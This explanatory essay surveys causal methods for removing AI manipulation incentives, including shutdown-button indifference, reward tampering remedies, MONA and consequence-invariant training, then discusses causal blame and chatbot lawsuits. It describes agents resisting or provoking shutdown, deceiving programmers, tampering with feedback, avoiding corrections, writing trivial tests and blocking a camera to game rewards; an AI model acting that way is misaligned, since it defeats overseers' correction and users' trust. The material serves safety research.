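A penalty's effectiveness depends on the accuracy of the predictions it uses. When the researchers trained a long-term recommender inside their learned model without a penalty, its predicted score was 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. The penalized recommender still had the higher predicted score, so the model could help a designer choose between the two. The model would be less reliable for deciding whether a recommender was safe enough to release, because it overestimated the manipulative one.

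Predicting changes in real people's beliefs is harder. Shen and colleagues asked four language models to predict each participant's second rating from the conversation. The predictions correlated moderately with the actual changes, but they were off by 14.3 to 16.6 points on average. Predicting no change for every participant would have given an average error of about 15.8 points. Newer models may do better, but a penalty based on predictions like these would often apply to the wrong conversations.

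In the water example, a penalty of more than 5 on the manipulative message would make the careful message score highest under ordinary scoring. Under path-specific scoring, a penalty of just over 1 on the careless message would be enough. Like any impact measure, either penalty brings back a control incentive, and it can also discourage the agent from giving honest information. A careful message that tells residents to boil their water is meant to change their beliefs, and an agent penalized for every such change might score higher by telling them nothing.

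### Checking total harm separately

Designers could instead keep the path-specific objective and reject any action whose total harm to people is too large. If they set the limit at 3, the careless message is rejected because the panic counts as a harm of 5. The careful message then has the highest path-specific score, 1 against 0 for the manipulative one.

This check requires only a total effect, which an ordinary randomized trial can measure, so it avoids the hardest problem in estimating path-specific effects. Carey points out that designers can likewise compare the spread of preferences across a population under two policies without knowing how any one person would have changed. But that comparison can miss large changes in individuals that cancel out. If a recommender turned half of a town's left-wing voters right-wing and an equal number of right-wing voters left-wing, the overall spread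 would look the same.

The check also has to measure what happens to people, because the wording of a message poorly predicts its effect. Shen and colleagues applied several existing tests for manipulative or unethical language to their conversations, and almost none of the results correlated with how much beliefs changed. The strongest correlation, for a general rating of persuasiveness, was only 0.14.

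The designers must now say what counts as harm, which the path-specific objective was meant to spare them. Setting a limit on panic is easier than ranking every belief a resident might hold, but it helps little with slow changes in political views that people disagree about. The limit must also stay out of the agent's training. If designers keep retraining the agent until it meets the limit, they will favor any version that makes harm harder to detect, for example by persuading residents not to report it.

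## Other training methods that cut a causal path

Keeping a safety test out of training stops its result from shaping the agent. Several training methods apply the same idea more broadly by cutting a path from the agent's actions to its training signal. Unlike the path-specific objective, most of them don't need a model of how people's beliefs and preferences develop, but each leaves some other incentive in place.

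### Ignoring a shutdown button

Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, developed Chris Olah's idea for an agent that ignores any effect it has through one chosen channel, such as a shutdown button that a person can press. When the agent compares its options, it treats the probability of a press as fixed by its current policy, so it does not favor an option for making a press more or less likely.

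In symbols, let $d$ be the agent's present policy, $d'$ an alternative, $B$ the channel and $C$ the outcome. The alternative's score is

$$v_d(d') = E[U(C)], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)),$$

where $do$ marks an intervention. The channel responds to an action drawn from $d$, and everything else responds to an action drawn from $d'$. The policy $d$ is optimal if no alternative scores higher than $d$ itself.

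Taylor gives an example with four actions:

| Action | Is the button pressed? | Utility if pressed | Utility if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 0 | 9 |

The agent has no reason to destroy the button, because doing so would lose it a paperclip and it ignores the effect on the chance of a press. But the only optimal policy is to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. The agent then treats the chance of a press as 50% whichever action it takes, so both actions seem worth 5. In fact both are worth 0, because nobody presses the button when the agent shuts down and somebody always does when it makes 10 paperclips.

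A comment on Taylor's post describes another drawback. Suppose a coin toss decides whether someone will press the button, and the agent sees the coin before it acts. The agent should make paperclips if the button will be pressed and staples if not. Instead it ignores the coin and always makes whichever product is worth more. An agent like this could see its operators preparing to shut it down and carry on as before instead of starting to limit the damage.

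Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, approached the same problem by adjusting the utility an agent gets when its shutdown button is pressed. Their agent has one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down after a press. They prove that the agent can gain by preventing a press if shutting down gives it too little utility, and by causing one if shutting down gives it too much. In the second case, the agent might deliberately do harm to alarm its programmers into pressing the button.

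Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for normal work, and the programmers press the shutdown button half the time. Deceiving them lowers the reward for normal work to 9 but lets the agent change the chance of a press to 0.1 or 0.9. The agent gains by making a press less likely if the reward for shutting down is below 7.75, and by making one more likely if that reward is above 10.25. If the reward for shutting down is 10, the same as for normal work, the agent does best by being honest.

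This approach is called utility indifference. In the version that the wiki entry *Utility indifference* describes, the agent receives a compensation after a press equal to

$$\theta = \max_a E[U_X \mid a] - \max_a E[U_Y \mid a],$$

where $U_X$ is the utility function for normal work and $U_Y$ the one for shutdown. The path through the person's decision is still there, but the agent gains nothing by steering that decision.

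According to the entry, an argument by Yudkowsky and Fallenstein is now thought to show a flaw in this version. The entry attributes the flaw to the minus sign in front of $U_Y$, which makes the compensation larger when the best available shutdown is worse. An agent with full compensation also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would tend to repair a broken button and would build only successors that obey shutdown commands. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

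They still thought it was better to remove the incentive to deceive people than to penalize deception. A penalty gives the agent a reason to look for ways to mislead people that the penalty's definition of deception doesn't cover.

### Protecting people's feedback

An agent that learns from people's approval can gain by changing how they give it. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to cut the path from an action to the feedback on that same action. At each step, the agent takes one action and asks a person for feedback on another, which it draws independently from the same policy. It learns only from that feedback.

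For example, suppose an assistant can either help a user, which the user rates 1, or tamper, which the user would honestly rate 0. Tampering adds 5 to whatever score the user gives next. In ordinary training, helping scores 1 and tampering scores 5, so the assistant learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, an assistant that tampers half the time raises the average score for both actions by 2.5. Helping then averages 3.5 and tampering 2.5, so the assistant learns to help.

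Uesato and colleagues prove that, for one of their two algorithms, this kind of tampering does not change the average training update. In a simulated 3D world, standard agents learned to tamper, but the decoupled agents did not.

The proof assumes that tampering shifts every score by the same amount, but persuasion is often more selective. If the assistant convinced the user that tampering was good, only the scores for tampering would rise. They would average 2.5, compared with 1 for helping, so the assistant would learn to tamper. The method also relies on people to judge an action's long-term value when the agent asks about it.

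People may also correct an agent's reward function while the agent is learning. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) studies this with a game in which an agent should collect diamonds. The reward function wrongly favors rocks until the agent visits a user, who corrects the mistake. The agent can also change the reward function by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary agent uses these squares to make both rocks and diamonds valuable, and collects both.

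One remedy is *current-reward-function optimization*, in which the agent scores its plans by its current reward function and so gains nothing directly by rewriting it. However, an agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behavior avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. Everitt and colleagues prevent this by having the agent plan as if its current reward function will govern all its later actions. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user, and in the game it ends up collecting diamonds.

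Another remedy is to train the agent on a *counterfactual reward function*, the one people would have given it if it had followed a safe policy. This works like a path-specific objective that treats the reward function as the delicate state. It removes the agent's incentive to manipulate people's corrections, but the agent can still benefit from finding out what those corrections would have been under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent with this kind of incentive might forcefully interrogate a user. The agent may also ignore a genuine correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy, such as an objection to an action the agent would not have taken under that policy.

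Both remedies assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own behavior. If people can read the reward function, the agent might gain by changing it to make itself look more cooperative.

### MONA

Agents can also prepare an exploit several steps ahead, for example by winning an overseer's trust and using it later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut the path that makes such plans pay. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each action only on the reward for that step, which by itself would make the agent shortsighted. To make up for this, an overseer adds a forecast of how useful the action will be later. In state $s$, the agent learns to choose the action $a$ that maximizes

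$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the rewards that actually follow in place of the forecast. If a misleading first message leads to a high score five steps later, ordinary training gives the message credit for that score. MONA gives it credit only if the overseer expected it to be useful.

The researchers use the graphical test for instrumental control incentives to prove that a MONA agent, when it acts, can have such an incentive only on the next state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. An ordinary agent can also have one on every later state and reward.

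#### Writing tests that are too easy

In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote 10 tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The code's score, which depended mainly on the share of tests the code passed, counted ten times as much as the score for the tests. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept another 500 for evaluation, and ran each method with 10 random seeds.

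After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test 10 times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later it switched to code that returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It earned less training reward but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

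Both agents received the same scores and differed only in whether the score for the code could influence how the agent learned to write tests. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn the full 0.1, and the code passes 70% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training then credits the thorough tests with 0.8 and the trivial ones with 1.1, while MONA credits both with 0.1.

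MONA therefore removed the agent's reason to prefer trivial tests but gave it no reason to prefer thorough ones. An agent that started out writing trivial tests might have kept writing them unless the overseer rewarded coverage.

#### Blocking a camera

The next experiment used a small grid, usually 4 by 4, with two boxes and a hole. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 per step. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, and a camera ended the task when it detected one going in. But the agent could block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in. If the intended solution took 8 steps, its total reward would be 0.92. If the exploit took 20 steps, its total would be 1.80.

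Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera. An agent that optimized one step at a time pushed in a single box, as intended, when the forecasts were accurate. When the researchers made the forecasts less accurate, agents had to optimize further ahead to finish the task reliably. Even with very noisy forecasts, agents with some planning lengths did well without blocking the camera.

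The researchers also used MONA to train an agent that always used the exploit, and the agent learned to stop. This shows that MONA can remove a learned exploit as well as keep an agent from discovering one. It worked here because the forecasts favored the intended behavior. The researchers had calculated them from a policy that already solved the task correctly, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well human forecasts would work.

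In a third experiment, on simulated loan decisions, MONA also prevented an exploit that ordinary training produced, but the exploit returned when approval depended on outcomes. A fourth experiment, in which two agents could collude across a series of auctions, was inconclusive because neither method led to stable collusion.

#### What MONA leaves in place

MONA removes the incentive to prepare people for later manipulation, but an agent can still gain by misleading the overseer within a single step. A coding agent can write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer, and a chatbot can tell users what they want to hear. In both cases, the remaining causal path runs from the action, through the overseer's beliefs, to the approval.

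The researchers advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate. That is easier for moves on a grid than for conversation, where a single message may persuade someone.

The forecasts also must not depend on what actually happens. If the overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the resulting score as the approval, the agent can gain by nudging the overseer into unknowingly completing an exploit. If the overseer uses a prediction market instead, traders may foresee that an exploit will score well and bid up its forecast.

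A MONA agent may also pass up good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers give the example of a move that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, made in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder, and people saw that it was brilliant only after the game. An overseer who also thought it was a blunder would have trained the agent not to play it.

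MONA can still produce an agent that is better than its overseer. The researchers prove that the trained agent does at least as well as an expert if the forecasts correctly predict the reward that expert would go on to earn from each position. The agent improves on the expert's choice at each step, but it never learns a long plan whose early steps look bad to the expert.

In 2025 the researchers proposed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, whose exploits developers could probably still detect and correct.

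### Training a predictor that ignores its own influence

A system that only makes predictions can also affect people. If developers reward it for being right about events it has influenced, it can earn more reward by making people more predictable. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose *consequence-invariant training* to prevent this. It requires that the effects of a predictor's released answers never help select one version of the predictor over another.

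Suppose two versions of a traffic forecaster fit past data equally well. After their release, drivers start planning their trips around the first version's forecasts, which makes traffic easier to predict. If the developers keep that version because it now makes fewer errors, they are selecting for influence over drivers.

Under the rule, developers use only a fixed set of data to train the predictor and to choose between its saved versions. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that result from combining a prior (a starting set of beliefs) with the data. The predictor can still answer questions about what its answers would cause. Developers can add later events to the data for a new predictor, as long as they don't favor versions that brought about particular events.

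#### Relabeling the future

Bengio and colleagues define the rule by imagining that someone relabels the possible futures. A permitted relabeling, $\sigma$, leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. For example, $\sigma$ might swap heads and tails for a fair coin tossed next year, along with everything that depends on the toss.

Write $Q(y \mid x)$ for the probability the predictor gives to $y$ when told $x$. The relabeled predictor, $\sigma Q$, answers each question as $Q$ would answer the relabeled question. A training objective $J$ is consequence-invariant if

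$$J(Q) = J(\sigma Q)$$

for every permitted relabeling. The training process must meet a similar condition: a step from $\sigma Q_{t-1}$ to $\sigma Q_t$ must be as likely as a step from $Q_{t-1}$ to $Q_t$.

An objective with a bonus for answers that made heads more likely would break the rule, because swapping heads and tails would change the scores. The Bayesian posterior is the same under every permitted relabeling, but so is a predictor that gives the same answer to every question, so invariance does not guarantee accuracy. Bengio and colleagues apply the condition to training, not to every intermediate version of the predictor, because a partly trained predictor will almost certainly make lopsided errors.

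#### A random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. The chance of moving up equals the predictor's published forecast, as long as that forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every forecast in this range is correct, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the predictor should publish, and it could choose forecasts that steer the number.

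One permitted relabeling swaps up and down. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore satisfy

$$Q(\text{up} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{up} \mid -z),$$

where $z$ is the current number. If it gives a 70% chance of moving up from 3, it must give a 30% chance of moving up from −3. To steer the number toward 5 from everywhere below it, the predictor would have to make upward moves likely from both places, which the equation rules out.

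Bengio and colleagues state two limits. First, the symmetry does not prevent steering toward a target that it leaves unchanged. Swapping up and down leaves 0 unchanged, so a predictor can steer toward 0 by making upward moves likely from −3 and downward moves likely from 3. Second, the strength of the protection depends on how many relabelings map the target event to a different event that the predictor's query language can express. They do not analyze how many such relabelings exist in realistic cases.

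The predictor can also satisfy the equation by pushing the number away from 0 in whichever direction it already leans. If the number stood for someone's position between two political parties, a predictor that drove people on both sides toward the extremes would satisfy this symmetry.

#### Predictions that change what people do

When a forecast affects the event it concerns, the system has to take its own influence into account before it publishes. Bengio and colleagues require the published probability $q$ to satisfy a fixed-point condition:

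$$q = Q(y \mid x, do(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)).$$

Here $\tilde{Q}$ is the published forecast, and the $do$ operator sets it to $q$. The forecast must still match the predictor's estimate when that estimate accounts for how people will respond to the forecast.

There may be several such forecasts or none. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing if the published forecast is below 10%, but a higher forecast frightens its customers and raises the chance to 90%. Forecasts of 2% and 90% both satisfy the condition, and the choice between them largely decides whether the bank survives.

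A traffic forecast can have the opposite problem. If drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a jam is at least 50%, the actual chance might be 20% after such a forecast and 80% after a lower one. No forecast is then correct once people have seen it. The smallest possible error is 30 percentage points, with a forecast of about 50%.

Bengio and colleagues leave these choices to a separate program around the predictor. The program may choose among consistent forecasts only by explicit, auditable criteria, such as the lowest predicted risk of harm. If no forecast is consistent, it can publish one that comes close. It can also withhold an answer that would raise the predicted risk of harm too far. The rule therefore keeps the choice of how to influence people out of the predictor's training, but someone still has to make it.

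#### A specification that is hard to test

Consequence-invariant training is so far a theoretical specification. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to test or certify from a system's behavior. To show a violation, a tester would have to find a relabeling that moves the relevant events, and real events rarely have a symmetry as simple as swapping up and down. The researchers hope to design an objective that satisfies the condition by construction.

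Training could produce a harmful predictor by accident, even without a signal that favors one. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely for harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor screens a chatbot's replies, and serious harm requires it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

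The researchers offer this number only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume that errors are independent. Real errors could be strongly related; for example, a predictor that underestimated the danger of friendly-sounding messages might make the same mistake with every user. The theorem assumes a limit on how much training can increase the share of dangerous predictors among those with similar scores. The reassurance it gives depends on that limit and on how rare dangerous predictors were to begin with. The researchers support both with informal arguments.

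### Comparing the cuts

| Method | Path it cuts | How it cuts the path | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor's proposal | Action → button press → utility | The agent takes the chance of a press as given | The agent pursues gains by other routes, even if they provoke a press |
| Utility indifference | Action → button press → utility | A press and no press are worth the same | The agent has no reason to keep the button working |
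| Decoupled approval | Action → feedback on that action | The agent learns from feedback on a separately drawn action | Tampering that favors particular answers can still pay |
| Current reward function | Action → later reward function → reward | The agent scores plans by its present reward function | An agent that foresees corrections may avoid them |
| Counterfactual reward function | Action → later reward function → reward | The agent uses the function people would have given it under a safe policy | The agent can gain by extracting information from people |
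| MONA | Action → later states → later rewards | The overseer's forecast replaces later rewards | The agent can gain by misleading the overseer within one step |
| Consequence-invariant training | Released answer → people's response → choice of predictor | Developers train and select on fixed data only | The program around the predictor still chooses how to influence people |

MONA is easier to set up than a path-specific objective because it doesn't require simulating how people would have changed under a reference action. But it cuts more causal paths. If a video service spends money on faster servers, a path-specific objective can credit the agent with later benefits that don't come through users' preferences, whereas MONA gives credit only for benefits the overseer foresaw.

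None of these methods stops an AI's actions from affecting people. Training a recommender one step at a time, as MONA does, would remove its incentive to influence users now to get clicks later. But users' preferences could still drift, as they did with Carroll and colleagues' next-click recommender.

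## The judgments built into the choice of paths

Designers who want an agent to ignore a causal path, and anyone who wants to blame an outcome on one, must first choose the path. They must decide which variables to include in the causal diagram, what to compare the action with, whose behavior to take as given, and which human responses to hold the AI responsible for. Data can show the consequences of each choice but often aren't enough to determine which choice is right.

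### One response or several

Suppose a savings app sends a message recommending a fund, with a button that buys it in one tap. The message raises the share of users who trust the fund from 20% to 60%. The fund later collapses, and everyone who bought it loses money. The chance that a user buys is:

| | Doubts the fund | Trusts the fund |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Message with button | 0.3 | 0.7 |

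The message raises the chance of a loss from 0.18 to 0.54, so the total effect is 0.36. If the analyst draws the human response as the decision to buy, all of the 0.36 runs through people, because nobody loses money without buying. If the analyst draws the response as trust, the natural indirect effect is 0.16 and the natural direct effect is 0.20. The 0.20 counts as direct even though it consists of people tapping a button because it is there.

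Both analyses are factually correct. The version with trust is the one to use for finding out whether the message persuaded people, and the version with the decision is the one for finding out whether a person made the final choice. The best reply to the charge that the choice of version is arbitrary is that the purpose of the analysis determines it. That reply works for a designer deciding whether to remove the button, but it works less well in a dispute about blame, where the company would rather focus on users' decisions and the users would rather focus on the button.

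Adding detail to the graph can make an effect impossible to estimate from data. People have to notice the message before it can affect them, and noticing it might affect both how much they trust the fund and how easily they buy it. If the analyst adds attention to the graph, attention becomes a recanting witness for the effect through trust, and the analyst can no longer determine the 0.16 from data.

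Adding variables also adds paths to choose among. Three mediators in a row can form eight paths from action to outcome, and ten can form 1,024. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that many such paths have no clear practical meaning, so they group effects by agent and by state instead. This grouping is easier to read, but it treats everything a clinician does as the same kind of response, from a considered override to a reflexive click.

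A single variable can also hide differences that matter. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give the example of total cholesterol, which combines a harmful kind with a protective kind. The effect of raising the total on heart disease depends on which kind goes up. Trust in a fund could be similar, since it can come from evidence or flattery. An experiment can test whether the two kinds of trust lead to different purchases. If they don't, an analyst predicting losses can safely merge them, but a court might still care which kind the app produced.

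### What the action is compared with

Suppose people spend 30 minutes a day on an app when it shows a personalized feed, 20 when it shows a list of the most popular posts, and 5 when it shows a blank page, because they still open the app out of habit. The personalized feed adds 10 minutes compared with the popularity list and 25 compared with the blank page.

The reference action also changes how the effect divides. Suppose the minutes break down like this:

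| | Visits a day | Minutes per visit | Minutes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized feed | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Popularity list | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| Blank page | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Treat the number of visits as the human response. Compared with the popularity list, the natural indirect effect is one extra visit of 4 minutes. Compared with the blank page, it is one extra visit of 1 minute. The full results are:

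| Reference action | Total | Natural direct | Natural indirect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity list | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Blank page | 25 | 20 | 1 | 4 |

The natural indirect effect is therefore 40% of the total in the first row and 4% in the second, although the feed and its users are the same.

Experiments on real platforms have used both kinds of reference. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023) switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in political polarization. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020) paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterms,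 and their views on policy became less polarized. The studies differ in other ways too, but Facebook could affect polarization even if its ranking algorithm doesn't.

When the question is about a policy, the reference should be what would exist under that policy. For example, a regulator considering a ban on personalization should compare the personalized feed with whatever would replace it. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't use profiling, and that option is an obvious reference for measuring the effects of profiling.

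Blame also requires a standard of conduct, which usage data can't provide. Negligence law usually compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care. If a careful company would have shown the popularity list, a careless one is responsible for 10 minutes. But the blank page is the closer comparison if a careful company wouldn't have offered young children a feed at all.

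A retrospective analysis that uses what actually happened as the reference must still choose an alternative to compare it with. Triantafyllou and colleagues mostly use this reference, but they note that any valid action could serve. Their figure of 0.82 for the sepsis patient compares the clinician's actual decision with giving vasopressors, and a different override would have had a different effect. Designers face a similar choice when they pick the default action for Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objective.

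### Taking people's trust as given

Suppose a company advertises a diagnostic tool as 95% accurate when its own tests showed 80%. Over a year, a clinician sees 100 wrong recommendations from the tool and accepts 90 of them. With honest advertising, the clinician would have accepted 60.

An analysis that starts with each recommendation takes the clinician's trust as given. It finds 90 errors that ran through the clinician's decisions and leaves out the advertising. An analysis that starts with the advertisement finds that the false claim produced 30 of those 90 errors. Both results are correct, but adding them would count 30 errors twice.

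The methods for tracing effects through agents take the first approach, so they leave whatever formed an agent's policy out of the model. An AI could also shape the policy itself, for example by giving easy, correct advice for months until the clinician stops checking.

Extending the graph further back brings in the advertising, but the clinician's trust also reflects their medical training, the hospital's decision to buy the tool, and how many patients they have to see in an hour. The same difficulty arises in debates about free will. *Living Without Free Will* (Pereboom, 2001) describes a series of cases that begins with neuroscientists controlling a man's reasoning and ends with an ordinary upbringing in a world where every event has prior causes. Pereboom argues that if the man isn't responsible in the first case, he isn't responsible in the last. Someone who rejects that conclusion has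 to say which kinds of influence excuse a person and which don't.

The reply is that every analysis has to hold something fixed, and that investigators can study the earlier act separately. A hospital could ask what effect each recommendation had given the clinician's trust, and then ask how the advertising affected that trust. This would take the company's conduct into account, but it wouldn't settle whether the clinician should have been more skeptical of an advertisement.

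### Informed, careless and manipulated responses

An AI assistant proposes a transfer, the user approves it, and the money is lost. Consider three versions:

- In the *informed* version, the user understands the risk and decides to take it.
- In the *careless* version, the assistant displays an accurate warning, and the user approves without reading it.
- In the *manipulated* version, the assistant falsely tells the user that the bank will close the account unless they approve.

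In each version, the user approves only because the assistant proposed the transfer, and the loss cannot happen without that approval. The direct effect is therefore 0 and the indirect effect is 1. Yet most people would hold the assistant responsible for far more of the loss in the manipulated version than in the informed one.

It helps a little to ask whether the user would have approved after taking in accurate information. The informed user would have, and we can suppose that the careless and manipulated users would not. But this test doesn't distinguish the careless user from the manipulated one. To do that, we need a view about what the assistant owed the user and what the user owed themselves, such as reading a clear warning.

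Philosophers also disagree about what manipulation is. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define it as hidden influence that exploits a person's weaknesses in decision-making. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines it as an attempt to give someone beliefs, desires or emotions that fall short of the standards for good ones. Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, describes it as influence exerted without care for whether it reveals good reasons to the person.

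These definitions can classify the same path differently. A companion chatbot might beg its user not to log off, saying it will be lonely. The user knows that it is software and that the company wants longer sessions. Nothing is hidden, so the plea isn't manipulation by the first definition. It is manipulation by Noggle's definition if the user's guilt is misplaced and if software can have intentions. Under Klenk's definition, which avoids the question of intent, the plea is manipulative if the company chose it because it keeps people online, without caring whether it gave them a good reason to stay.

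Adding a variable for the person's deliberation to the graph, and treating any effect that bypasses it as manipulation, would not settle this disagreement. Every message passes through a person's eyes or ears and then through some interpretation, and analysts would have the same disagreement about which parts of that process count as deliberation.

### When a person's act breaks the chain

Hart and Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* (1959) that lawyers and ordinary people stop tracing a harm backward when they reach a free, deliberate and informed human act intended to bring it about. In one of their examples, someone throws a lit cigarette into dry bracken. If a normal breeze spreads the flames to a forest, the smoker caused the forest fire. If the flames are dying and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. In both cases the forest would have survived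 without the cigarette.

In a causal graph, this rule blocks any arrow from an earlier cause into a voluntary act. A manipulated approval leaves the path open, because the user was neither free nor informed. A careless approval usually leaves it open too, because the user didn't choose the result. The case of the informed user is less clear than that of the stranger with the petrol, because the user accepted a risk of loss but didn't want to lose.

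An AI's maker may still be responsible for harm that runs through a human's response, even if that path is blocked in the analysis. Hart and Honoré recognized that people can also be responsible for inducing someone else's voluntary act or for giving someone the opportunity to do harm.

A competing test is whether the human response was one of the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), if conduct is negligent partly because someone may respond to it in a certain way, that response doesn't relieve the negligent party of liability, even if the response is a crime. On this test, the defendant is still responsible for a predictable response, however freely the person chose it.

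The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached different results in two cases where a man died by his own voluntary act. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The court quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because an informed adult had chosen to take the drug. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner of sound mind died by suicide in a police cell. The police had a duty to guard against his suicide, so the court held that it did not break the chain of causation. It also held him partly responsible and halved the damages. *Kennedy* was a criminal case and *Reeves* a civil one, and only in *Reeves* was the person who died in the defendant's custody. An analyst could draw a causal graph with the same three variables for both cases, but it would leave out the duty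 that decided *Reeves*.

AI systems make the two tests diverge further. Suppose one user in a million would act on a chatbot's dangerous answer. Nobody could foresee that any particular user would do so, but a company with 200 million users should expect about 200 such acts. Each act may still be as free and deliberate as the stranger's. Likewise, as a recommender gets better at predicting how people will respond, their responses become more foreseeable without becoming less voluntary.

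### Chatbot cases in court

American courts have begun to hear cases about what users did after talking to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleges in her complaint that his death was the predictable result of months of manipulation by the app's characters, according to Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a summary by lawyers for the family. No court has found this to be true.

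In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. According to Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, the judge reasoned that the defendants owed a duty of care because, by releasing the app, they had created a foreseeable risk of harm that they were in a position to control. Whether the boy's own act broke the causal chain between a breach of that duty and his death is a separate question. The ruling decided only whether the allegations, if true, would support the claims, and the parties settled in January 2026 without a trial.

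The claims in *Garcia* used different reference actions and different paths. In the failure-to-warn claim, the comparison was the same app with a warning, and the path ran through the mother, who said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. In the defective-design claim, the comparison was an app with safeguards such as age checks, and the path ran through the boy's conversations.

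The judge also ruled on which paths count. Product liability could cover harm from defects in the app but not from ideas or expressions within it. Goldman (2025), in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls this distinction illusory because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. A graph supports part of this objection. A missing age check can harm a child only through what the child then reads, so blocking every path through the conversations would remove the design claim as well. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. This traces the harm back to the design, but the harm still passes through the words.

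If chatbot output is protected speech, the First Amendment might rule out liability for harm along paths that run through it. Tech Justice Law reports that the judge concluded the output was not speech. But in the heading Goldman quotes from the ruling, the court said only that it was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage".

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleges that ChatGPT helped him prepare. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to its filing, quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), he had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. Kang's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (2025) reports that the company also argues that his misuse of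 the platform caused his actions.

These arguments concern different parts of the causal graph. The earlier suicidal thoughts bear on the total effect, which depends on what would have happened without ChatGPT, although an existing risk doesn't show that he would have died anyway. The referrals concern a protective path, which could exist alongside a harmful one, and counting them doesn't measure how much they helped. In the misuse argument, the defendant contends that the tracing should end at his own conduct. The defendant also cites his statements to ChatGPT that people had ignored his cries for help, which would add other people's inaction to the graph. All of these are claims by one party to the lawsuit, as is the family's account on the plaintiff's side.

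In April 2026, a judge let a federal suit against OpenAI continue alongside a similar one in state court. The suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. As Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports, the judge based the decision on whether the state case would resolve the federal one, and didn't address what caused the deaths.

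Foreseeability is also in dispute in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation. Rinkerman quotes the announcement, which relies on the rule that someone who aids or counsels a crime is as responsible as the person who commits it. Under that rule, helping with a voluntary crime is a wrong in itself, much like Hart and Honoré's category of inducing an act, and responsibility is not divided between paths.

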